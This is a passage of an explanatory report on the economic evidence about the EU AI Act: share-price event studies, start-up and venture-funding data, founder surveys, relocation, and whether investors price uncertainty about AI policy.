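| 21 May 2024 | Member states adopt it |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
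| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Authorities start to enforce the rules already in effect |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, apply (originally 2 August 2027) |

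The last two dates come from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU agreed in 2026. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the American law firm Orrick, attributes the delay partly to a lack of technical standards. A stand-alone system already on the market in December 2027 must comply only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendments also give simpler paperwork and lower penalty caps to some companies with up to 749 employees.

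### European experience as an asset

The most direct evidence on share prices comes from *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (Chen, Wang and Zhou, 2026), a working paper published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in August 2026. Its event study of the April 2021 proposal found that companies with both a deeper EU presence and faster AI hiring earned higher returns when the Commission announced the plan.

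Their explanation is that investors value "jurisdictional capital", a company's accumulated experience of operating under a particular legal system. A bank that European regulators have supervised for decades already has the lawyers, the records and the habit of documenting its decisions. If it wants to use AI to assess loans, complying with the new duties may cost it $10 million, compared with $30 million for a newcomer. This advantage is valuable only if the company plans to use AI, so having both the experience and the plans matters more than having either alone.

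As this explanation predicts, the effect was larger for high-risk AI, which carries the heaviest duties, and for companies with earlier experience of compliance. It was also larger for companies with a stable, concentrated EU presence, as one would expect if the asset is familiarity with particular regulators. Company size, foreign exposure and lobbying did not explain the result. They could have mattered because big multinationals can spread compliance costs over more sales, and lobbyists may have helped to shape the proposal.

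Studying a combination of traits also removes some of the noise that troubles event studies. A test of this kind can take the form

abnormal return = a + b·E + c·H + d·(E × H)

where E is the depth of a company's EU presence and H the speed of its AI hiring. Good news about the European economy would lift every company with a large EU presence and appear in b. Enthusiasm about AI would appear in c. Only news that matters especially to companies with both traits changes d.

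That news may not have been about regulation. On the day it proposed the Act, the Commission also published an updated plan to increase investment in AI across Europe, and companies expanding in AI there were the most likely to benefit. This would produce a positive d even if nobody valued experience with regulators. The larger effect for companies with compliance experience is evidence against this explanation, since there is no obvious reason they would benefit more from a subsidy. But the study covers only one announcement.

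### A gain relative to whom?

The finding is about differences between companies. It does not show that the proposal raised the value of companies with European experience, let alone of companies in general. Suppose the abnormal returns had been these:

| | Slow AI hiring | Fast AI hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Small EU presence | −0.2% | −1.0% |
| Large EU presence | −0.4% | −0.5% |

Every group lost value. Fast hirers did 0.8 points worse than slow hirers among companies with a small EU presence, but only 0.1 points worse among companies with a large one. The difference of 0.7 points is d, and a researcher would correctly report that European experience protected companies expanding in AI. If every return in the table were 1.5 points higher, all four groups would have gained value and d would still be 0.7.

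Abnormal returns make the overall effect even harder to see, because they exclude the market's own movement. If the proposal had reduced the value of every listed company by 1%, the market would have fallen by 1% and the typical abnormal return would have been zero. Companies based outside Europe do not provide an unaffected comparison group either. The Thomson Reuters Foundation analysed 2,973 companies and found that 47% of those citing the Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU (Euronews, 2026).

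A relative advantage can still be worth a lot if it keeps competitors away. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argued that the Act would probably make the European market harder to enter, which might make the profits of companies that succeed there more secure. Chen and colleagues have some evidence for this. Companies well established in the EU and expanding in AI later earned a larger share of their revenue there when their competitors were less established.

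But that share is a percentage of the company's total revenue, so it can rise without any growth in European sales. A company that earns $4 billion in the EU and $6 billion elsewhere has an EU share of 40%. If its sales elsewhere fall to $5 billion, the share rises to 44%. The duties for high-risk systems also had not taken effect when the paper appeared, so the shift can reflect companies' preparations for them but not the cost of meeting them.

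*US capital market consequences of the Brussels Effect* studied another EU law, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which requires companies to publish environmental and social data. American companies directly exposed to the directive through their European subsidiaries had significantly negative abnormal returns around the key events in its passage. A higher discount rate seems to have caused the losses, since the companies' shares also became more volatile. The subsidiaries also gave these companies experience of European law, but that evidently mattered less than their exposure to the directive.

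Some evidence suggests that shareholders can welcome AI rules in absolute terms. Gies College of Business (2025) describes a study of American state and local AI laws by Ciconte, Urcan and Rozario, which found that shareholders viewed laws against the misuse of AI favourably. The researchers concluded that such laws reduce companies' risk. These laws are narrower than the EU AI Act, so the result is only weak evidence of how investors would price the Act.

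### What investors knew in April 2021

The Commission had announced its intention to regulate AI in a 2020 white paper, and a draft of the proposal leaked about a week before the official text came out on a Wednesday. Fortune posted Kahn's (2021) report, *Europe proposes strict A.I. regulation*, at 7:48 a.m. in New York, while European exchanges were trading and before American ones opened. Share prices on both continents could therefore react the same day, but only to what the leak had not already revealed.

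Widening the event window to include the leak adds noise. If a share's unexplained daily movement is 2%, the noise is about 2.8% over two trading days and about 5.3% over the seven from the leak to the day after publication. A short window, however, probably understates the advantage of European experience, because investors had begun to price it a week earlier. It could also overstate that advantage if the official text was milder than the draft for companies with large European operations, since their returns on 21 April would partly reflect relief.

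In April 2021, investors were also pricing a proposal that might not pass or might change before it did. The duties for high-risk systems will now begin more than six and a half years after the proposal. At a 10% discount rate, a dollar saved in December 2027 was worth about 53 cents in April 2021. Investors at the time presumably based their estimates on an earlier start date.

The content changed even more than the timing. The 2021 text, which ITIF (2021) criticised as the most restrictive AI law in the world, sorted AI into prohibited, high-risk and limited-risk uses. Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models later, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022. The returns that Chen and colleagues measured are therefore evidence about companies that use AI in lending, recruitment or medicine, not about the Act's cost to frontier developers, which train the most capable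 general-purpose models. OpenAI and Anthropic also had no listed shares in 2021.

### The deal, the vote and the postponement

The December 2023 deal would be a better event for measuring the cost of the rules for general-purpose models, because it settled their main terms. But it came on a Saturday, so shares could not react until Monday, when investors were also reacting to other news from the weekend. The listed companies with the most at stake included Microsoft and Alphabet, whose market values change by far more on an ordinary day than any plausible cost of compliance. Parliament's vote in March 2024 is even less useful, because investors had strong reason to expect the law to pass after the deal.

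The postponement benefited companies with high-risk systems, but probably by too little to detect in their share prices. For example, at a 10% discount rate, a company worth $100 billion without the Act would lose $5 billion of that value if compliance cost $500 million a year. Postponing those costs by 16 months reduces their present value by 12% (1/1.1^(4/3) = 0.88), which is a gain of about $600 million, or 0.6% of the company's value. The exemption for systems already on the market adds to the gain, but less for products that their makers keep changing.

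Investors learned about the delay in stages. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), and Parliament backed it on 26 March 2026 (Akin, *European Parliament Votes to Simplify AI Regulation*, 2026). Talks broke down on 29 April (Narrative Radar), but negotiators reached an agreement on 7 May (SAIG). If the total gain was 0.6%, each of these dates would have moved the share price by a few tenths of a percent at most. By MacKinlay's calculations, a test on one company has almost no chance of detecting an effect that small.

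The breakdown of talks in April is still the most promising date for a study. Most of the other news made a delay more likely, so a general rise in technology shares could be mistaken for a reaction to that news. A company that stood to gain from the delay should have lost value when the talks failed and recovered it eight days later. A general market trend would be unlikely to produce that pattern in many such companies but not in others.

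Sudden restrictions are much easier to see in share prices. Italy banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 with almost no warning. Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% during the ban, according to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, the asset manager Mirova's summary of a study by Bertomeu, Lin, Liu and Ni. The direction is believable, but the size is hard to explain. The ban lasted about four weeks, and at a 10% discount rate, a company's entire cash flow for one month is worth only 0.8% of its value. Either investors feared a longer or wider ban, or the estimate includes something besides the loss of ChatGPT.

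### When companies announce AI projects

Researchers can also look for the Act's effect by testing whether investors respond differently to a company's AI plans when the company mentions regulation. Keil, Martin and Schiereck (2026), in *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, collected 526 AI-related announcements made between 2015 and 2024 by members of the STOXX Europe 600, an index of large and medium-sized European companies. The average return over three days was small but statistically significant, at −0.176%. For a company worth €50 billion, that is a loss of €88 million.

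The reaction was less negative when the company named a specific technology, worked with an AI specialist or made its announcement after the release of ChatGPT. References to EU rules such as the AI Act made no significant difference. This result does not show whether European investors care about the Act, because they can read the law themselves and learn little about its cost from a mention in a press release. Companies also choose whether to mention it, and those that do may be the ones best prepared to comply.

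The test may also have had little power. Nobody could refer to the AI Act by name in the first years of the sample, so probably few announcements were relevant. Suppose 50 of the 526 were. If the average return of −0.176% is significant at the 5% level, the three-day returns had a standard deviation of at most about 2%. With that much variation, the difference in average returns between announcements that mentioned EU rules and the rest would have had to be about 0.6 percentage points to be significant, more than three times the average reaction to an AI announcement.

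The overall negative return doesn't show that investors fear regulation either, because it could mean that they expect companies to waste money on AI. The return improved after ChatGPT's release even as the Act came closer, which fits that explanation better than fear of the Act.

### Optimism that fades

Investors can also change their minds about a law once companies start to implement it. In *The Impact of the EU's Digital Markets Act*, Verlooy, Meier and colleagues (2025) studied a European competition law that restricts how "gatekeepers" such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta run their platforms. The market responded positively to announcements of the law, but the optimism faded when the gatekeepers began to put it into practice. Verlooy and colleagues suggest that investors first hoped for more competition, then worried that compliance would be hard to enforce. As with Facebook's fine, investors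 may also have feared something worse than the law the Commission announced.

How much a law moves share prices depends on how investors expect authorities to enforce it. *Impact of Antitrust Regulations on Firm Market Value* (2025) finds stronger reactions to Chinese antitrust legislation than to European or American legislation, and attributes the difference to a belief that Chinese authorities have more discretion in enforcement. In April 2021, investors knew nothing about how regulators would enforce the AI Act. Companies with long experience in Europe may have looked well placed because investors expected enforcement to resemble what those companies already knew.

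The Digital Markets Act is an imperfect guide to the AI Act because it targets a few dominant platforms and is meant to weaken their position, while the AI Act covers companies of every size. Still, the Digital Markets Act shows that a favourable reaction to a proposal can fade once companies have to comply. Researchers cannot test whether this happens with the AI Act's high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

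## The EU AI Act and start-up funding

Most companies that build AI products in Europe are too young to have a share price. Fixed compliance costs also burden small companies most, so any harm from the AI Act should appear early, in the number of start-ups founded and the money they raise. Two studies examined whether such harm followed the Commission's proposal of the Act in April 2021. One found that the EU fell behind the United States in founding AI companies. The other covered only medical AI and found no lasting change in device approvals or patents.

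### Fewer new companies

The evidence of a decline comes from a December 2025 student thesis at the Politecnico di Milano. It applies difference-in-differences to Crunchbase data on more than 55,000 AI start-ups from 2005 to 2023, comparing the EU with the United States before and after the AI Act was proposed. The EU had significantly fewer new start-ups relative to the American trend. The result held in several robustness checks, and further analyses took account of the rest of the world and the GDPR.

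With so many companies, even a modest decline can be statistically significant. If the EU gained 2,000 AI start-ups in the two years before the proposal and the United States gained 6,000, a fall of about 7% in the EU relative to the United States would be significant, assuming founders decide independently. As with the GDPR estimates, a relative fall may also mean only that start-up formation grew faster in the United States.

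ChatGPT's release in November 2022 makes uneven growth of this kind likely. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2025), in *Prompted to Start*, found that as generative AI spread, industries more exposed to it had 20% more start-ups founded than less exposed ones. If exposed industries produced half of American start-ups but only 30% of European ones, the boom alone would add 10% to the American total and 6% to the European one. Comparing the two would then make it appear that the AI Act had reduced the number of European start-ups by nearly 4%.

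Late reporting may also exaggerate the decline, as it may have done in the first GDPR study. If Crunchbase had recorded 60% of the American start-ups founded in 2023 but only 50% of the European ones, Europe would appear to have lost a sixth of its new companies that year.

In the thesis, the GDPR had only a slight and temporary effect, even though it imposed binding duties and large fines. It is odd that the AI Act would have deterred more founders, since it was still a draft throughout the period studied. The explanation suggested in the thesis is uncertainty and expected compliance costs, which can matter before any duty applies. If that is right, the decline should be concentrated among start-ups planning high-risk uses such as recruitment or lending, because the 2021 draft required little of the others. A triple difference, like the one Jin, Leccese and colleagues used for the GDPR,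 could test this by comparing high-risk and low-risk start-ups on both continents.

### Medical AI

Much medical AI is high-risk under the Act, so medical devices are a good place to look for an effect. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) uses six years of public data on approved devices, patent filings and venture funding to compare the periods before and after the Act was announced. It finds no sustained, statistically significant change in approvals or patents. Average values in the funding data did differ between EU and non-EU countries, but this is weak evidence that the Act reduced funding, because European companies raised less money than American ones long before 2021.

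Studies of this kind usually fit one trend line before the event and another after it:

outcome = a + b·t + c·A + d·A·s

t is the number of months since the data began, A is zero before the announcement and one after it, and s is the number of months since the announcement. The coefficient c measures an immediate jump, and d measures a change in the slope. The method needs no comparison group, but it assumes that the old trend would have continued without the announcement.

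It also can't reliably detect small effects when the counts are low. Suppose Europe approves ten AI devices in an average month, with random variation of about three, and the data cover 36 months on each side of the announcement. An immediate drop would have to reach about 29% to be statistically significant, and about 42% for the study to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. The study would usually miss a 10% fall, which would matter a great deal to investors.

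Europe's medical device law, the MDR, began to apply a month after the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so it would have been very hard to tell which law was responsible for any fall in approvals. Approvals did not clearly fall, which suggests that neither law did dramatic damage at once, unless the rapid growth of medical AI hid it. It may also have been too early to see an effect, because many of the devices approved in the following years must have been in development before the proposal.

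Both studies can be right, because a drop in companies founded in 2022 would take years to reduce the number of approved devices, and medical AI is only a small part of the industry.

### Where the money went

Venture funding has recovered since the Commission's proposal, although most of the money goes to American companies. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* gives these figures for 2025:

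| | Raised by AI companies based there | Share of world total | Invested in AI by venture investors based there |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $194 billion | 75% | $124 billion |
| EU | $15.8 billion | 6% | $14.5 billion |
| China | $13.9 billion | 5% | $17.2 billion |
| United Kingdom | $13.8 billion | 5% | $20.7 billion |

The last column leaves out about $36 billion from investors whose country the OECD could not identify.

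According to S&P Global (2026), private equity and venture capital firms based in the EU invested $6.8 billion in local AI companies in 2025, 83.3% more than the year before, and $6.21 billion in American ones. The number of local deals fell from 438 to 392, and the average local deal doubled from about $8.5 million to $17 million.

Two companies may explain most of the increase. Mistral, the French developer of large language models, raised $1.99 billion, and Helsing, a German defence company, raised $695 million. If S&P Global's total includes both rounds in full, all other investment came to about $4.1 billion, only 11% more than the 2024 total. Mistral raised its money in the year the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, so those duties evidently did not deter its investors. Helsing's round is weaker evidence, because the Act exempts AI made solely for military use.

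*Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) shows how much a single entry can distort figures on AI venture capital. In the European data for 2025, IT infrastructure accounts for 65% of AI venture capital, and most of that share comes from one combination of investor and country. In the EU's member states, IT infrastructure accounts for only 28%, and the data show no rebound above the 2021 level.

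Worldwide, AI companies raised $257.3 billion in 2021, $123.6 billion in 2023 and $258.7 billion in 2025. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, a peak year, so a before-and-after comparison would show a sharp fall in funding even if the Act had no effect. Comparing Europe with America solves this problem only if both follow the same cycle. If American funding fell by 50% and European funding by 60% because foreign investors withdrew first, the Act would appear to have reduced European funding by 20%.

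The EU's AI start-ups depend on foreign investors for large rounds. The European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025), by the StepUp StartUps consortium, found that EU investors provide most of the money in rounds under €10 million but only 26% in rounds above €25 million. American and British investors supply most of the late-stage capital. The GDPR had already made American investors less willing to lead European rounds, so researchers could easily misattribute part of that reluctance to the AI Act.

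Europe's smaller venture market explains far more of the gap in AI funding than investors' reluctance to back AI there. Between 2020 and 2025, American venture investment totalled €1.33 trillion, of which 34%, or about €450 billion, went to AI. Europe invested €252 billion, of which 18%, or about €45 billion, went to AI. If Europe had also put 34% into AI, it would have invested €86 billion, still less than a fifth of the American figure. The AI Act might account for some of the difference between 18% and 34%, but it can hardly explain why Europe had so little venture capital overall.

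### What founders and investors said they would do

Researchers can avoid having to separate the Act's effects from other influences by asking start-ups and investors about it directly. *AI Act Impact Survey* (Liebl and Klein, 2022) covered 113 start-ups in six EU countries and 15 venture capital firms in late 2022. Liebl and Klein worked at appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, and national AI associations helped with the survey. About half of the start-ups expected the Act to slow their AI development, while about 16% expected to benefit.

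Few start-ups were considering leaving the EU. The share considering either moving outside the EU or giving up AI was 16% according to the survey's summary, but around 12% according to its main text. The two figures may have different denominators, since the 113 start-ups gave 142 answers to the question. Eighteen answers would be 16% of the start-ups but just under 13% of the answers. Both figures include start-ups that might stay in the EU and stop developing AI, so neither shows how many were considering moving.

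A third of the surveyed start-ups thought their main product would be high-risk, and the share could be as high as half with uncertain cases included. The Commission had assumed 5% to 15%. The start-ups may have misjudged their own products, since 35% had not looked into the Act before the survey. But an investor would face the same uncertainty, and could reasonably offer less for a company whose product might be high-risk.

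The investors expected high-risk companies to become less attractive and low-risk ones slightly more attractive. According to ActuIA, a French AI news site, 36% said the Act would lead them to move money to start-ups outside the EU, 42% to European start-ups that don't use AI, and 15.8% planned to invest more in EU start-ups. These percentages represent about seven, eight and three answers, so a couple of different replies would have changed the results noticeably.

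One of the investors said it had already moved its first major high-risk AI investment from the EU to the United States "just for the risk of this kind of regulations". A healthcare start-up developing a system to predict dangerous brain pressure in intensive care patients told Liebl and Klein that it was seriously considering giving up high-risk AI for music and other creative work. Certification under the MDR alone would cost it €300,000 to €400,000 after a wait of about a year, and it had already dropped a project to predict hospitals' demand for blood because their data protection officers could not release the data. If the company gave up medicine, the AI Act would be only one of three reasons, along with MDR certification and access to data.

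Later surveys found more founders willing to leave, but not necessarily because of AI rules. DutchBasecamp, which supports start-ups, surveyed 155 European founders for a report it launched with the technology trade association CCIA. Of these founders, 24% had moved their headquarters or were considering it, mainly because of regulation. In another survey, reported by IT Brief UK, 29% of European founders said they would consider moving to the United States for better access to capital. The reasons founders give may depend partly on the survey's topic.

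Founders also blame regulation for delays and lost features. ACT, an association of app developers, reports that nearly 60% of developers in the EU and the UK had delayed a launch and that more than a third had removed or downgraded features. British companies have to follow the AI Act only if they serve users in the EU. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* says that companies cut features largely because of data handling and safety checks, which suggests that privacy law was partly responsible.

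### Who actually moved

Far fewer companies leave than say they might. The Commission's Joint Research Centre found that between 3.3% and 4.3% of venture-backed start-ups had moved their headquarters, according to ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts*. That was ten times the rate for comparable companies without venture capital. Investors' demands may explain part of the difference, but ambitious companies are also more likely to raise venture capital and to seek an American market.

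Interviews with companies that left support the first explanation. The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026) draws on 71 interviews with founders and executives. Most of their companies had left the EU, while a few were started abroad by European founders. Fifty-five went to the United States and 13 to Britain. Their main reasons were larger markets and easier access to funding, and 11 said investors had explicitly asked them to move. Many founders also complained about regulation, including the AI Act, which they thought made it harder to experiment.

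The Act can't have been the main cause of most of these moves, which took place between 2010 and 2024. The Act's first bans applied only in February 2025, and only founders who left after it was proposed in April 2021 could have been reacting to it. The interviews also included no comparable companies that had stayed, so they can't show whether companies that left complain more about regulation than those that stayed.

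All 71 companies kept their technical staff and research in the EU. Many had done what investors call a "flip", in which a new American company takes ownership of the European one. The founders may spend some time in America and hire a sales team there, but some American parents are little more than shell companies. A flip does not exempt a company from the AI Act if it still has users in the EU.

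A flip can still distort the funding statistics, because a database that assigns companies to countries by their headquarters will count a flipped start-up as American. Suppose Europe has 100 AI start-ups and America has 200, and five of the European ones flip without moving any engineers. The database would then count 95 in Europe and 205 in America, and a difference-in-differences study would show a European loss of about 7%.

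## AI policy news and the returns investors demand

At least one venture fund moved an investment out of the EU because of the AI Act more than a year before the Act passed. Investors in listed companies may also respond to undecided AI rules by demanding a higher return for holding the shares. This could lower share prices even if no government ever adopts a strict rule.

### How an undecided rule lowers prices

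Suppose a share will be worth $110 in a year if the law stays the same. The government is considering a restriction that would reduce that value by $20 and a subsidy that would add $20, and each has a one-in-four chance. The share's expected value is still $110, so an investor who requires a 10% return would pay $100 today. But if the same decision would also affect most of the investor's other shares, the investor may require 12% and pay only $98.21. The share is then $1.79 cheaper today even if the government ends up doing nothing, in which case an investor who bought at $98.21 earns 12%.

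*Political uncertainty and risk premia* (Pastor and Veronesi, 2013) provides the theory behind the extra 2%. In its model, a government decides on a fixed date whether to keep its current policy or switch to one of several others. The government cares about investors' wealth, but each new policy would also hurt it politically, and investors can only guess how much from debates and negotiations. Political news changes the odds of each policy. The policy affects every company, so all share prices move together and investors demand a premium for the risk.

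In Pastor and Veronesi's main example, the premium is about 3% a year when the current policy works badly and a change is almost certain, and close to zero when the policy works well. A more realistic version of the model has a premium of about 1.3% in a weak economy and half that in a strong one. All these figures come from assumed parameters, not from data. The premium also grows with the differences between the possible policies, from 0.8% when they are fairly similar to 7% when they are very different. This matters for AI because proposals range from hardly any rules to a halt in development.

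The government's power to change policy can also support share prices, because investors expect the government to drop policies that do badly. In the model's worst economic conditions, this protection outweighs the uncertainty, so prices are higher than they would be if the policy could never change.

The evidence for the premium is weaker than the theory. Pastor and Veronesi compared an index of policy uncertainty with US stock returns from 1985 to 2010. Returns over the next three, six and twelve months were higher when uncertainty was high, but the relationship was never statistically significant. They also tested whether the premium was larger in a weak economy. All 15 estimates had the predicted sign, but only six were significant at the 5% level.

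In the model, a policy affects all companies equally. AI rules would affect some companies far more than others, so any premium for AI policy should show up as a difference in returns between the shares of more and less exposed companies.

### From newspaper articles to a risk factor

In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Yanhui Shen (2026) used news coverage to look for such differences. Shen began with 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 and kept the 7,787 that contained both an AI term, such as "chatbot", and a risk term, such as "threat". These made up 0.31% of the newspaper's articles in 2016 and 7.7% in 2025.

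A topic model, which groups words that tend to appear in the same articles, found 18 recurring topics. An article can mix several topics, so a story about a data centre might be 60% about energy and 40% about jobs. Shen read the 20 most typical articles for each topic, used an OpenAI model as a second reader, and kept the 14 topics for which at least five articles discussed harm from AI.

Shen then matched these topics to the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts risks from AI into seven domains and 24 subdomains. A language model converted each topic's 50 most typical words and each subdomain's definition into numbers that represent their meaning. The closer a topic was to a subdomain, the more weight it received there. Only four domains received any weight: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. For each of them, Shen calculated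 a daily news factor:

factor = sum over the day's articles of (topic's share of the article × topic's weight in the domain)

For example, one topic about politics has a weight of 36% in the misinformation domain. An article that is half about this topic adds 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18 to the day's misinformation factor. Because news coverage is partly predictable, Shen subtracted a forecast based on the previous day's level and kept only the surprise. The next step was to estimate how each American share moved with these surprises over the previous three months:

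R = α + β·S + standard factors + ε

Here R is the share's daily return above the risk-free rate and S is the surprise. The standard factors are the market's return and, in most versions, the returns associated with traits such as company size. A share with a high β tends to rise when the newspaper prints more of that kind of news than expected.

Shen tested in two ways whether investors earn more on shares with a high β. First, Shen sorted shares into five groups by β each month and compared the next month's returns of the most and least sensitive groups. The part of the gap that the standard factors do not explain is the alpha. Second, Shen ran a Fama-MacBeth regression on about 3,700 individual shares, relating their returns each month to their sensitivities to all four news factors at once. The average of the monthly coefficients is the price of risk, the extra return per unit of β.

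| News factor | Topics behind it | Monthly alpha | Significant prices of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | 4 | −0.37% to −0.33% | 0 of 30 |
| Misinformation | 1 | 0.49% to 0.57% | 30 of 30 |
| Malicious use | 5 | 0.42% to 0.47% | 0 of 30 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 10 | −0.25% to −0.10% | 0 of 30 |

Only the misinformation factor carries a reliable premium. The Fama-MacBeth results are the better evidence for this premium because they hold whether Shen estimates β over three, six or twelve months. With three-month estimates, they also hold when the sample ends before ChatGPT's release.

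The portfolio results are less convincing. Only two of the five misinformation alphas are significant at the 5% level, and the raw gap in returns, 0.43% a month, is not significant even at the 10% level. Across all the versions Shen tried, 24 of 75 alphas were significant at the 10% level, and none of those 24 used the twelve-month estimates. The alphas for malicious use are almost as large as those for misinformation, so the two factors differ less than they appear to in the last column of the table.

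### What half a percent a month is worth

How much a higher required return lowers today's price depends on how long investors go on requiring it. If they require an extra 0.5% a month from a company that generates $10 billion a year and would otherwise be worth $100 billion, the value changes as follows:

| How long the premium lasts | Value today |
|---|---|
| Three months | $98.5 billion |
| One year | $94.2 billion |
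| Forever | About $62 billion |

Shen's results do not support the huge effect that the last row would imply. Shen sorts the shares again every month, so the alpha belongs to whichever shares are in the most sensitive group at the time. The difference in β between the most and least sensitive groups is 0.0916 when Shen forms them, but 0.0044 in the following month. About 95% of the measured difference disappears, which suggests most of it was noise. If the true difference is that small, 0.5% a month is a surprisingly large reward for the risk.

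Timing may explain some of the noise. To avoid using information that investors did not yet have, Shen matches each day's news with the next trading day's returns. Investors usually react to important public news on the same day, so these estimates of β miss much of the reaction.

### Is the factor about policy?

Shares that rose with the factor earned higher returns, the opposite of what one would expect from the factor's name. If a rise in the factor meant more harm from misinformation, these shares would act as insurance against that harm, and investors would accept lower returns on them.

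Shen interprets the factor as a measure of how clear AI policy is. Its peaks coincide with news about governance, including the passage of the EU AI Act, the White House's executive order on AI and technology companies' voluntary safety commitments. If such news makes the rules clearer, a rise in the factor is good news. Shares with a high β then do well when policy becomes clearer and badly when it becomes more uncertain, so investors demand a premium to hold them, much as in Pastor and Veronesi's model. The companies most sensitive to the factor also invest more, and earlier research has found that policy uncertainty discourages investment.

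This explanation is plausible, but Shen chose it after seeing the result. Shen had predicted that the misinformation factor was the most likely to carry a premium, but had not predicted the premium's sign or cause. Almost any factor has some important events at its peaks, so a reader who already knows the sign can usually find an explanation that fits.

The misinformation label also has no effect on the result. The whole factor comes from the one topic about politics, whose most common words include "trump", "tiktok", "election" and "biden". The topic's 36% weight is the same every day, so the factor is the newspaper's daily coverage of that topic multiplied by 0.36. Multiplying by a constant does not change which shares are most sensitive to the coverage. Nine of the topic's 20 most typical articles did not discuss harm from AI. The premium could therefore be for exposure to elections or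 to the dispute over TikTok, and fast-growing companies might be sensitive to those too.

If the factor measured clarity about policy in general, it should fall when policy uncertainty rises. Its correlation with changes in a standard index of economic policy uncertainty is −0.045, which has the right sign but is close to zero. This is some evidence against both that explanation and the idea that the factor merely tracks general political uncertainty. It provides little evidence about AI policy, which is only a small part of what the index covers.

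Technology companies are no more sensitive to the factor than other companies, which is odd if the factor measures AI policy. But a company's exposure to AI depends only loosely on its industry. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) measured how share prices move with the consumption of AI, and the travel company Expedia and the power company NRG Energy were among the most exposed.

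A bigger problem is that news about a law can make investors less certain. Reyes (2026) built a monthly index of uncertainty about AI from American newspaper coverage of AI's links to jobs, investment, regulation and the wider economy. Reyes reports that it rises sharply around both policy actions and major AI developments. Shen treats policy actions as a gain in clarity. Both could be right about different events, since a bill's first draft raises questions that its final text may settle, but researchers cannot distinguish these cases by counting articles.

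All of Shen's news also comes from one newspaper, whose editors decide which policy debates get attention. Repeating the tests with an index built from more sources would help check whether this affects the results. The *AI Uncertainty Index* from ESCoE, a British research centre for economic statistics, uses major news outlets in the United States, Britain and several other European countries. But it covers uncertainty about all of AI's economic effects, so even a clear premium would not show that investors care about AI regulation.

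Shen's study also cannot show whether investors demand a premium for safety risks. The repository has a domain for AI system safety, which includes dangerous capabilities and AI that pursues its own goals, but none of the 14 topics received any weight there. Inadequate regulation falls under "governance failure", a subdomain of socioeconomic and environmental harm. That domain carries no reliable premium, but it combines ten topics, from layoffs to electricity demand, so a premium for governance failure alone could easily have gone undetected.

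### Earnings calls, options and company filings

Newspapers cover the whole market, but a company's conference calls can show which rules worry its managers and investors. In *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, Kris Shen (2025) measured companies' exposure to AI by the share of AI terms in their call transcripts. Between 2009 and 2023, stocks of the most exposed 10% of companies returned 0.96% a month more than those of the least exposed 10% when companies were weighted by size. When companies were weighted equally, the most exposed returned 0.32% less, which is not a significant difference.

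Kris Shen attributes this contrast to a difference between two kinds of company. Large companies that already use AI heavily have the most to lose from new rules, so investors demand higher returns to hold them. Small companies just starting with AI have more to gain from new opportunities, so investors accept lower returns. But large AI companies also did far better in those years than most people had expected, and unexpected good news raises returns even if investors never demanded a premium.

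Option prices help avoid this problem because they reflect what investors expect rather than what later happened. Among S&P 500 companies, options implied expected returns that were 0.45% to 0.73% a month higher for the most exposed tenth. This makes luck a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show that regulation is the cause. The method infers expected returns from how volatile investors expect a share to be, and AI shares may be volatile because nobody knows how much the technology will earn.

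The most direct test goes against the regulatory explanation. In a separate measure, Kris Shen counted only AI terms that appeared in the same sentence as terms about regulation, and companies that scored higher on it earned significantly lower returns. The regression gives small companies as much weight as large ones, so it is not a fair test of the claim about large companies. Still, if the explanation is right, a measure of regulatory exposure should work better than one of general AI exposure. Another method, designed to account for risks that the standard factors miss, mostly found no significant premium. Better support comes from an event study in which the most exposed companies lost value relative to the least exposed after President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

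*Measuring the Cost of Regulation* (Calomiris, Mamaysky and Yang, 2026) tracks the burden of regulation in general by counting regulatory terms along with words that indicate whether the burden is rising or falling. The second count is needed because companies use regulatory terms both when they are worried about a new rule and when they are pleased that an old one is ending. In American companies' earnings calls from 2009 to 2019, a rising burden was followed by slower growth, lower profitability, less debt and higher share returns. Most of these effects were weaker for large companies.

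This combination helps separate the cost of current rules from the risk of future ones. Higher compliance costs should reduce profit margins at once, whereas a greater risk of future rules should lead companies to borrow less and investors to demand higher returns. Calomiris and colleagues see signs of both and think the risk is probably more important, though they could not test this formally. However, nearly all the variation in their measure is specific to one company at one time, and in theory investors earn no premium for risks they can diversify away. The higher returns may instead be a recovery after investors overreacted to bad news on the call.

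Climate policy provides a closer parallel to undecided AI rules. Basaglia, Berestycki and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Policy Uncertainty and Firms' and Investors' Behavior*, found that uncertainty about climate policy made exposed companies' shares more volatile and lowered their returns, apart from any effect of actual policy changes. Lower returns are compatible with a risk premium because the price falls before investors earn the higher return. In the example of the $110 share, the price first falls from $100 to $98.21 as investors become worried, and the share earns 12% only after that. A study will therefore find a loss if it measures returns while uncertainty is rising, but a gain if it starts afterwards.

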